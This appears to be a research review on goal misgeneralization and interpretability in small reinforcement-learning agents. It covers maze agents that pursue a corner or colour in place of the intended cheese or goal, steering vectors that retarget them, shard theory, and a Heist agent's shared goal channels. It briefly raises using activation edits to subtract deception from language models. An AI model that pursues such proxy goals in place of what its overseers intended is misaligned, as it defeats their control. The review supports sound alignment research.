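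In the last experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare cases among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random play when both lines were of a single pure colour. They conclude that an explanation of one trained network may not hold for the next one trained by the same procedure. That applies to the 89% too, and to most networks examined in detail, since researchers usually study one or a few.

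### Scoring every colour and shape

Brown and Young asked more broadly whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue when faced with this kind of choice. They built their own mazes of 8×8 squares, where each square has a 0.2 probability of being a wall. The agent receives a 128×128-pixel image, in which each object takes up 16×16 pixels. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 points for every other step. The goal can be black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals.

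The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, producing 96 more. For the modelling, they added 190 agents trained with a worthless second object, the distractor, also in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. The tests also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair of the resulting 24 objects.

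The 89.73% accuracy of the single score per object comes from the full set of agents and excludes near-ties, pairs of objects whose shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Brown and Young also averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to measure how much an agent valued "red" or "cross".

On average, shape mattered more than colour, but the results varied widely. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while one trained on a red diamond went for red things and only weakly for diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, was the weakest.

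Preferences for a colour as well as a shape could survive a second stage of training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond, and then a cross of another colour, still went for both blue things and diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new one weak. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

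### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces each agent, whose network has 4.8 million weights, with ten numbers, and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe an object by a list φ with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
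2. Let w be the ten numbers that stand for the agent. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. The table S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature carries over to another.
3. Turn values into choices. If the maze contains objects a and b, the probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither. With a single object, the probability is p = e^v / (e^v + 1).
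4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps so as to increase J = p + τ·h(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it keeps p from climbing all the way to 1.
5. Start the next stage, if there is one, from the w that the previous stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w, and repeat.

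The slope that guides step 4 is, when there is no distractor,

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

It becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage raises the goal's value to about that level and then stops. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is 1.43. The change is always in the direction Sᵀφ, so each stage moves w along the shortest path to a point where the goal has its target value. The parts of w that don't contribute to the new goal's value stay the same.

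For example, if all values start at zero and learning about one feature does not affect the others, each stage divides the missing value between the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, these strengths are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

An agent that trains on a red diamond needs 1.43 in total. Red gets 4.5/8.0 of it, or 0.81, and the diamond gets 0.63. If the agent then trains on a red cross, it already values that goal at 0.81, because the goal is red. Only 0.63 is missing. Red gets about a third of this and the cross gets the rest, 0.41. An agent that starts directly with the red cross has the full 1.43 to share out, and the cross gets 0.95. These are the values for four training histories:

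| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent trained only on the red cross reaches the blue cross with a probability of 50% and the red ring with 31%. The agent trained on the red diamond first has the opposite preference, with 29% for the blue cross and 52% for the red ring, even though it also finished its training on the red cross. Neither agent was trained to reach a blue object or a ring.

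This example shows all the patterns from the experiments. The diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red grows stronger, and the cross gains little because red already predicts most of the reward. Psychologists call this last effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young were partly inspired by the Rescorla-Wagner model, which describes such learning in animals.

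The real fit also lets features affect each other. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent saw in training, while training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler versions of it. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted choices are from the observed ones, so lower is better. Accuracy is the share of pairs, again excluding near-ties, for which the method correctly predicted which object was more popular.

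| Version | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.71 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.10 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 84.16 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.28 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | – |

Using only the last stage raises the loss by about a third. Ignoring the order of the stages raises it by almost nothing, which is surprising because the method's appeal is that it simulates training step by step. Order matters mainly when two goals share a feature, and Brown and Young acknowledge that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not capture its effect fully.

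The method has only 57 parameters for all 298 agents, so it has little capacity to memorize them. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, the loss barely rose, to 0.153. In a harder test, they fitted the method to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The loss rose to 0.185, still about half that of a uniform guess.

The 87.71% accuracy is somewhat flattering because it is based on how often the agent reached each object out of all episodes, including those in which it reached neither. Leaving out the episodes without a choice lowers the accuracy to 79.03%, probably because many pairs then count that did not before. For example, an agent that reaches one object in 4 of 100 episodes and the other in 1 has almost no preference by the first measure and a strong one by the second. The 79.03% is also fairer to compare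 with the 89.73% from the object scores, which describe the same kind of two-way choice. The difference between them is roughly the accuracy lost by predicting from an agent's training alone instead of watching it choose first.

### Why colour wins in one study and shape in another

The simplest explanation is the number of pixels each object covers. In the original experiment the goal was often a speck or missing, so the agent could use almost nothing but colour. In Brown and Young's mazes every object covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. The 5×5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek also show shapes clearly, and shape did seem to matter there when both objects were visible in the grid that an agent used. But Brown and Young also used a different network, Nature-CNN instead of IMPALA, and no one has varied the resolution alone.

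The choice of objects also matters. A test with a yellow gem and a red line favours the gem, which matches the training object's colour, because the line appears in only one of the two grids that made the training object visible. In Brown and Young's measurements, whether colour or shape wins depends on the objects even within one set of mazes. Crosses beat red, but red beats diamonds, so testing only a red diamond would have suggested that colour wins.

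General principles could not have predicted whether an agent would follow colour or shape, because they support either result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention the argument that a network should favour colour, which is present in the pixels, over shape, which it has to work out. Brown and Young cite earlier findings that convolutional networks classify objects by shape more than by colour. Koch and colleagues expect agents to prefer simpler proxies, but applying this idea requires knowing what is simple for a particular network and its images. Yellow, for example, seems simple to a person, but the network receives it as a pattern of values across three colour channels.

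Brown and Young get around this by measuring the strength of each feature in trained agents and using those measurements to predict other results. The method works within their mazes, but it requires a list of the relevant features in advance. For the yellow line, most people would have listed "yellow" and "line", but the outcome often depended on brightness in the red or the green grid.

Chance also limits how well an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its training. Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, and their method does not account for the random seed, so it makes the same prediction for every agent with the same history. Of the 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on the yellow line, some chose the green line over the gem and others did the reverse. Even with a perfect account of the training procedure, one could predict only how many agents like these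 would make each choice.

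## Finding and steering the cheese goal inside a maze agent

When training doesn't settle which goal an agent ends up with, researchers can also look for the goal inside the trained network. Alex Turner and collaborators tried this in early 2023 with one of the corner-maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They found places in the network that mark where the cheese is, and they could often make the mouse ignore the cheese or walk somewhere else by changing the numbers there.

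Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first described the work in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Seven months later, a paper of the same title by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) added more measurements. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In its training mazes, the cheese was at a random spot within the top-right 5×5 squares.

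### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. Because the mazes have no loops, the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner are the same until they split at one square, called the *decision square*. If the cheese is on the path to the corner, there is no decision square, and we can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two it was trying to reach.

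Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a fork and those with the cheese in the training region. In the 5,239 that remained, the mouse had to turn away from the corner to get the cheese, and it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The network trained with the cheese only in the single corner square does ignore the cheese.

The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the maze alone. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, and tested it on mazes they had held out. Three distances were enough for most of the accuracy:

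| Features used | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| All three distances | 82.4 |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without the straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7 |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4 |

The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increases. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese that was further from the corner.

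The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is a surprising predictor of the mouse's choice, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If a policy is trained to maximize discounted reward, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the mouse to pursue it, even though the network receives the whole maze at once.

The evidence that the straight-line distance from the fork matters is rather thin. It is strongly correlated with the number of steps from the fork, and leaving it out lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. The team repeated the analysis on 13 networks from the series, with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15. In all 13, greater values of the other two distances predicted a lower chance of the agent reaching the cheese, but the straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three networks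 and the opposite effect in one. In the comments on the forum post, the team also reported that this distance did not improve some predictions on a second set of 10,000 mazes. Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps.

The mouse sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team saw this clearly after Ulisse Mini suggested drawing an arrow in every open square of a maze to show which way the network would tend to move from there. In one maze, the arrows led to a dead end some way below the corner. The researchers at first treated such cases as exceptions but later decided that the agent pursued more than the cheese and the corner.

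### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and slightly negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse was slightly less drawn to cheese but otherwise behaved as before. By moving the cheese around, the team found 11 channels whose activations follow it.

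A channel that follows the cheese may also carry other information, such as where the walls are. To check, the researchers *resampled* the 11 channels:

1. They ran the network on one maze, A, and noted its most probable action at the fork.
2. They ran it on a different maze, B, and recorded the activations of the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on A again, but overwrote the 11 channels with the numbers from B.

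If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in B. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

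A second measure was less favourable. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the result with 11 other channels picked at random:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to where the cheese is. But if they carried only its location, the average change of 0.88% should have been close to zero. Instead, it is higher than for the random channels. The researchers suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions in general. They also point out that an average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones. At most squares in a maze only one move makes sense, so a different choice at the fork hardly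 affects the average.

### Moving the target by hand

Turner guessed that moving the positive numbers in channel 55 would move the mouse. He chose a spot in the maze, set the one activation that corresponds to it to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. (The team had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on a single maze.)

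Steering doesn't work for every target. The mouse is easiest to steer to places on or near its usual path to the top right corner, and it sometimes ignores the edited activation, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. In the later measurements, average success fell as mazes grew, although Turner and colleagues had the impression in the forum post that steering worked better in larger mazes.

For those measurements, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and made each square of the maze the target in turn. They scored each attempt by

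P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of taking each correct step on the direct route. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These are typical probabilities for one step, not chances of arriving. A mouse that took every correct step with a probability of 0.65 would complete a ten-step route without a slip only about 1% of the time, though it could still get there after pausing or turning back.

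Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover. Hilton's team had found the same limit when it removed the CoinRun agent's saw feature.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first successful edit was cruder and came before anyone had looked at single channels. Let A be the activations of the middle layer. The *cheese vector* is

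c = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

with the mouse at its starting square both times. As the mouse then moves through the maze, the researchers replace the activations at every step with

A′ = A + αc

where α is −1 to subtract the vector and +1 to add it. If a layer had only two activations, which were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1). Subtracting it from activations of (2, 5) later in the maze would give (1, 4).

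At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese. After the first step this isn't guaranteed, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. Even so, over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent instead, so the effect doesn't come from just disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese.

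Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, but adding it should make little difference because the network already detects the cheese. If he is right, a vector from one maze should also work in another with cheese in the same place. It did, as long as the two positions were within about two squares of each other.

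One commenter found this unsurprising, reasoning that subtracting the cheese from an image's pixels would trivially remove it, and that a layer still mostly decoding the image should behave similarly. But the effect wasn't always the same as hiding the cheese. In some mazes the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were gone, while in others it took a different path from the one it took with no cheese present.

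The dependence on position limits the method. In CoinRun the screen scrolls with the player, so a saw keeps changing its place in the image, and a vector recorded at one moment would soon be out of date. When Turner realized this, he lowered his estimate that such vectors could match the earlier saw edit from 70% to 40%. (He raised it to 60% a few days later, after further results.)

### Adding the corner

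A colleague told Turner that if the method was any good, it should produce more than one vector. In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner describes how he gave himself a day to find another. Mazes smaller than 25×25 sit in the image with a margin of wall around them, and Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze reached closer to the corner of the image. Turner therefore opened a corridor through the margin to that corner and defined the *top-right vector* as

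t = A(maze with the corridor) − A(original maze)

again with the mouse at its starting square. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper has the two mazes the other way round, but their appendix and Turner's post both give this order.)

Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the top right, even in the maze where it would otherwise have stopped at the dead end. Subtracting it did nothing, the reverse of what happened with the cheese vector. Halving the vector weakened the effect, but multiplying it by five did not make the effect much stronger, and at twenty times the mouse mostly tried to go down and left. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although one from a small maze led the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

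Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks in the series. It worked on every network that ever takes detours to reach cheese, though the result is uncertain for the 2×2 network, which rarely does.

He couldn't explain why each vector worked in only one direction. Grietzer's idea might explain it if it also applies to the corridor. Subtracting the cheese vector would remove cheese that is in the image, and adding the top-right vector would add a corridor that is missing. The opposite edits may have failed because adding the cheese vector would supply cheese that is already there, and subtracting the top-right vector would remove a corridor that doesn't exist. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why adding the top-right vector had no effect in some small mazes, which also lack the corridor.

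### A goal or a belief?

Turner and colleagues called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why they didn't say that it encodes the agent's *belief* about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should first change the agent's picture of the maze, not what it wants. On this reading, editing channel 55 misleads the agent about where the cheese is without changing its goal, like giving a hungry person the wrong address for a restaurant.

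The team replied first that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger a slightly different computation that leads the mouse to the cheese under different conditions. The team also replied that any motivation, analyzed in enough detail, consists of steps that don't look like motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking" is shorthand for the part of the network that moves the mouse toward a target that follows the cheese, and that part includes a record of the cheese's position.

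The experiments fit the belief reading at least as well. Channel 55 marks the cheese even in a maze where the mouse walks past the turn that leads to it. The mouse also ignored the target when the channels were resampled from a maze with cheese far from the corner. Some other part of the network must determine whether the mouse pursues cheese it has located, and that part would be a better candidate for the goal. Turner and colleagues admitted that they did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses these channels. Mini and colleagues claim to be the first to pinpoint "goal representations" in a trained policy network, but the tests do not establish this if a goal means more than a location.

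The dispute is partly about words, but the commenter also had a practical worry. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond unpredictably to a false belief, so editing its beliefs would not be a reliable way to control it. Editing its values might be reliable, if any part of the agent can properly be called its values. The team agreed that retargeting was unlikely to be practical for very capable systems. They were more interested in how training builds such circuits.

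### Shard theory and the forecasts

The project grew out of *shard theory*, which holds that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. On this view, the maze network has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and the cheese shard is strongest when the cheese is near the corner, where the mouse found it in training.

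Turner later argued in the comments that the results count against a common view of training, in which reward selects the goal and the network's inductive biases only decide between goals that earn equal reward. Going to the 5×5 corner region doesn't earn full reward in training, because the agent still has to find the cheese there. If reward strictly took priority, the agent should have learned to pursue cheese everywhere. Another commenter doubted that anyone held the strict version of this view, which would imply that networks memorize their training data.

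The agent can also be described more simply as heading for the top right and taking the cheese when the cheese is close. That rule earns full reward in the training mazes and produces roughly the behaviour the team observed elsewhere. It could be called two goals rather than one strategy if its two parts are separate inside the network. The best evidence for that separation is that the cheese and top-right vectors each changed one tendency and could be combined.

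The team tried to guard against explaining everything after the fact. Turner posts as TurnTrout, and before the results came out TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to record their own forecasts. He explained that the team members had each written down theirs during the project, to avoid fooling themselves with hindsight. Several of his forecasts are public:

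- He gave a 30% chance that his first idea for a top-right vector would work, and it did.
- He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least seven of the other 14 networks, which turned out to be too cautious.
- He forgot to record a forecast for retargeting the mouse through channel 55, the most striking result.

A successful forecast supports shard theory only if other views would have led to a different prediction. The clearest such case is the effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, and reasoning from discounted reward alone would not lead one to expect it. However, it is less stable than the effects of the other two distances.

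### Later studies of maze agents

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied these networks again using heat maps of the pixels that influence each move. When they removed the cheese from a maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it was simply biased towards moving up, they built a maze where it could go up but the useful route led left. It went left with a probability of 96%, so it was navigating and not just repeating the same move.

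They also considered whether the mouse goes to the corner on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. When they put it there, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This result does not support the idea, though they tested only one maze.

Trim and Grayston examined channels one at a time and found none that singled out the cheese, either in the first layer or at the start of the second block of layers, shortly before the layer with channel 55. They then treated each position in the first layer as a point with 64 coordinates, one per channel, and grouped similar points. Some of the groups corresponded to the cheese, and others to the mouse, corridors and corners, so the first layer did contain this information, spread over several channels. Their method mostly failed in the layer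 with channel 55, where nearly all the positions fell into one group.

The newest maze study, by Brown and Young, examines agents' behavior rather than the inside of their networks. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices by giving each object a fixed score. Such scores could still fit an agent whose interest in cheese varies from place to place, because they summarize choices over many random mazes, where differences in distance would largely average out. An agent could consistently prefer crosses to rings on average and still go for whichever was nearer in a given maze. The study also found that agents trained on goals with a greater number of different features went on to pursue a wider range of objects.

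### From mazes to language models

Turner and colleagues ended their first post with the *algebraic value-editing conjecture*, which holds that the same arithmetic could change important properties of many kinds of model without retraining. For a language model, a researcher would record the activations on a prompt that invites a nice answer and on one that invites an unpleasant answer, take the difference, and add this "niceness vector" while the model writes other texts. They also raised the possibility of subtracting deception this way, with the verdict "Probably not. But maybe."

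In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that the method could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered the estimate to 35% on 4 March because other vectors had failed in the maze agent, then raised it to 65% on 9 March after getting new results and learning of related work. His team had already run preliminary tests on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 by the time he published the top-right vector at the end of March.

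A post on steering GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, followed on 13 May 2023 and linked back to the maze work. *Activation Addition*, a paper co-written by Turner, Mini and Monte MacDiarmid from the maze team, came out in August. Another post applied a related method to Meta's Llama 2 in January 2024. The connection between the cheese vector and this work is well documented, since many of the same people tried the same kind of subtraction on the maze agent before trying it on language models.

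Steering vectors predate the maze work. Turner took the idea for the cheese vector from earlier work on a "truth vector", and the first post also cites Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used differences between steering vectors to change the style of a language model's sentences. Mini and colleagues claim only to have shown that such techniques can steer a reinforcement-learning policy.

Turner returned to the comments under the maze post to claim credit for his forecast after Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude", a language model altered by editing its activations, attracted wide attention. He wrote that he had made the forecast well before anyone ran steering vectors on large language models, but this is hard to reconcile with the post's own reference to Subramani and colleagues. He also thought that later researchers had cited the maze and GPT-2 work too rarely.

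## An agent with several goals in the Heist game

The maze agent had only one object to look for, so studying its network couldn't show how an agent distinguishes between several targets. A network might give each target its own channels or use the same channels for all of them. Heist is a good game for testing this because the player may have to collect keys of three colours before it can reach the gem.

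### The key vector

In 2023, Wei, a student in the MIT PRIMES research programme, made the first attempt to extend the subtraction that had worked on the maze agent from cheese to keys, using a different game. *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the *key vector* as the activations when the agent sees a key minus the activations when the key is missing. In the paper's made-up example, the activations are (3, 4, 1, 2) with the key and (1, 1, 0, 2) without it, so the vector is (2, 3, 1, 0). Subtracting it at the starting position gives exactly the activations for a level with no key. As with the cheese vector, the subtraction is no longer exact once the agent moves.

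Wei trained PPO agents on two small MiniGrid games, DoorKey and Four-Rooms. His slides say that subtracting the key vector still makes the agent avoid the key after it has moved, but they also list replicating the maze results in the new games as future work, so the key vector is better treated as a proposal than as a result. The vector is also hard to test in MiniGrid. The cheese vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was in nearly the same part of the image, and a MiniGrid agent sees a small area that moves and turns with it, so the key's position in the image keeps changing.

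### An agent that masters Heist

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examines an agent that plays Heist. A summary appeared online in late 2025 or 2026. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding platform Manifund mentions a degree under Shock on interpreting reinforcement-learning models but doesn't name the thesis.

Heist is hard to learn from a few hundred levels. Keshari's PPO agents did no better than random play on new Heist levels, and *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that PPO scored 29.6 and that a new training method raised the score to 71.0. The Cape Town agent trained with PPO on unlimited levels for about 800 million steps, and its average reward reached 9.99 out of 10.

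The Heist agent's network has five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's 15, following the design in *Understanding RL Vision*. This leaves fewer layers to analyse, but the small network failed to learn a successful policy from a fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, which the full-sized network can do.

In ordinary levels, the keys always come in the same order: blue, green, red. With the locks removed, the agent could walk straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. It then tended strongly to continue in the usual order, with the gem last. Like the agent in Keys and Chests, it collected keys it didn't need. Every key in training had a lock to open, so the agent never had a reason to learn to check for locks.

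### The same channels at different strengths

To see how the network distinguishes targets, the author built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. As the agent walked, the author recorded four versions of every image, which differed only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The author then averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid and tracked this average through the episode.

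The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. For example, if a channel's average activation goes −3, −2, −1 during the walk to a blue key and −2, −1, 0 during the same walk to a green one, the two sequences have a correlation of 1, and only the constant difference between them distinguishes the keys. The measured correlations averaged 0.956 in one of the later convolutional layers (conv3a) and 0.931 in the last one (conv4a).

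The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the walls and the agent's route are identical in all four versions. Any channel that follows the agent's progress will rise and fall in the same way whatever the object is. The differences in activation strength are more informative, but they could reflect either the colour of the target or how much of the level remains. The order of the keys never changes in training, so a lone green key looks like a level in which the agent has already used the blue one.

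### Steering with one number

If the strength of the activations determines the target, shifting all of them should change it. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each of the four arms. The edit is

A′ = A + b

where A is all the activations in a layer and b is a single number added to every one of them. The cheese vector, by contrast, had a separate value for each activation. These are some of the results:

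| Layer | Number added | Object collected | Share of trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93 |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94 |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52 |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75 |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2 |

Steering vectors of the kind used in the maze gave much less control over this agent than adding one number did. The gem was the hardest target to steer to in most layers, but an edit to the first layer sent the agent there in 50% of trials, compared with the 25% expected if it chose an arm at random. Large shifts made the agent more likely to collect nothing, though it could usually still find its way.

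The useful numbers came from trying many, so the best percentages are probably somewhat inflated. Nor was it possible to predict which number would lead to which object. The red key required a negative shift in conv4a, while a positive one worked best in conv2a. A simple scale from "blue" to "gem" would not produce this pattern.

### Marking the places still to visit

The author then looked at how the activations varied across the grid. In an ordinary episode, they were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the activations around that key jumped to nearly zero. In one channel of conv4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. The author calls this *spatial gating*.

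This would explain why a positive shift leads the agent to the green key. Raising all the activations makes them resemble those from later in an episode, when the agent has already collected the blue key. The same idea doesn't explain why a negative shift leads to the red key. The author suggests that the signal might somehow wrap around, but this explains little.

For a more direct test, the author set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero. The maze was unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but in every trial it went to the unedited arm. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it away every time, and leaving out just one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

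The thesis summary gives two descriptions of the negative numbers that don't fit together well. In one, they mark places worth visiting, and in the other, they suppress future targets until it is time to pursue them. If they suppressed a target, setting them to zero should attract the agent to it, but the agent stayed away, which favours the first description.

Alternatively, the edit may remove more than the mark. The same channels may also carry information about corridors, and without it the rest of the network might process the arm as solid wall. An agent would avoid such an arm whatever lay in it, just as this one did. To help separate the two explanations, one could set only the negative activations to zero, or check whether the edited agent still walks through an arm that is its only route to a key.

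### Which target, and which way

The author also trained linear probes on each layer's activations, some to predict which object the agent was after and others to predict the direction of its next move. The layers are listed in order from the image to the output, and "fc" stands for the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones.

| Correct predictions (%) | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
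|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The author concludes that the network first identifies its target and then computes a route to it. The probes support the first step well, since the target is almost perfectly readable from conv2a through conv4a and harder to read in later layers. The second step is less clear, because direction is about as readable in conv3a as in fc1, and the convolutional layers may already do much of the route-finding.

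The lowest numbers in the table are suspicious. In conv1a, a probe with access to the whole layer identifies the target no better than chance, yet the author found five single channels there that each identify the blue key more than 90% of the time. A linear probe could rely on those channels, so its failure may be a problem with how it was trained. The result for fc3 is also odd. If that layer compresses the information into the final action probabilities, as the author writes, the direction should be easy to read there.

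### Why sparse autoencoders did not separate the keys

Sparse autoencoders, which can split shared channels into separate features, have had some success with other game-playing agents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie expanded 512 activations of a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent into 2,048 features and allowed 50 of them to be active at once. One feature responded when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent less likely to turn back. However, about 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 games.

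In the Heist agent, each of the shared channels might have mixed a "blue key" feature with a "green key" feature. The author therefore trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, each with four times as many features as its layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, so the autoencoders had not lost anything important.

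The sparse autoencoder's features were no more specialized than the channels. Setting one feature to different values at the same spot in the maze could send the agent to different objects. This makes sense if the network distinguishes its targets by activation strength. A sparse autoencoder separates concepts that correspond to different combinations of channels, but blue and green keys would then share one combination and differ only in its strength. A single feature of varying strength describes that more simply than two separate features.

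The author takes this as confirmation that the network works by sharing. But most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they don't establish what the features do in ordinary play. The author acknowledges this and puts more weight on the zeroing experiment, because zero is within the normal range.

Sparse autoencoders did recover task concepts in a sorting game, where the agent must learn by trial and error which bucket each shape belongs in. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, some features matched particular actions under a particular hidden rule. That agent receives the game as a list of symbols instead of an image, so the type of input could explain the difference from the Heist result as easily as the number of goals could.

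### Task, architecture or method

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the maze agent's channels tracked the cheese, while the Heist agent seems to use the same channels for every target. The thesis suggests that networks may represent goals differently when they have several.

The maze study could not have found channels shared between targets, however, because its mazes had only one kind of target, the cheese. A channel that tracks the cheese might track targets in general and respond just as well to a key. The two networks also differ in depth and width. The layer with the cheese channels has 128 channels, while the Heist agent's last convolutional layer has 32, so the Heist agent may use the same channels for several targets because it has fewer channels available.

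The easiest check would be to swap the methods used on the two agents, which requires no new training. Mini and colleagues copied channels from one maze into another and checked whether the agent's behaviour followed the position of the cheese. Researchers could do the same with the blue key in Heist, and could add a single number to a whole layer of the maze agent. If the two agents then looked alike, the contrast between them would have come from the methods.

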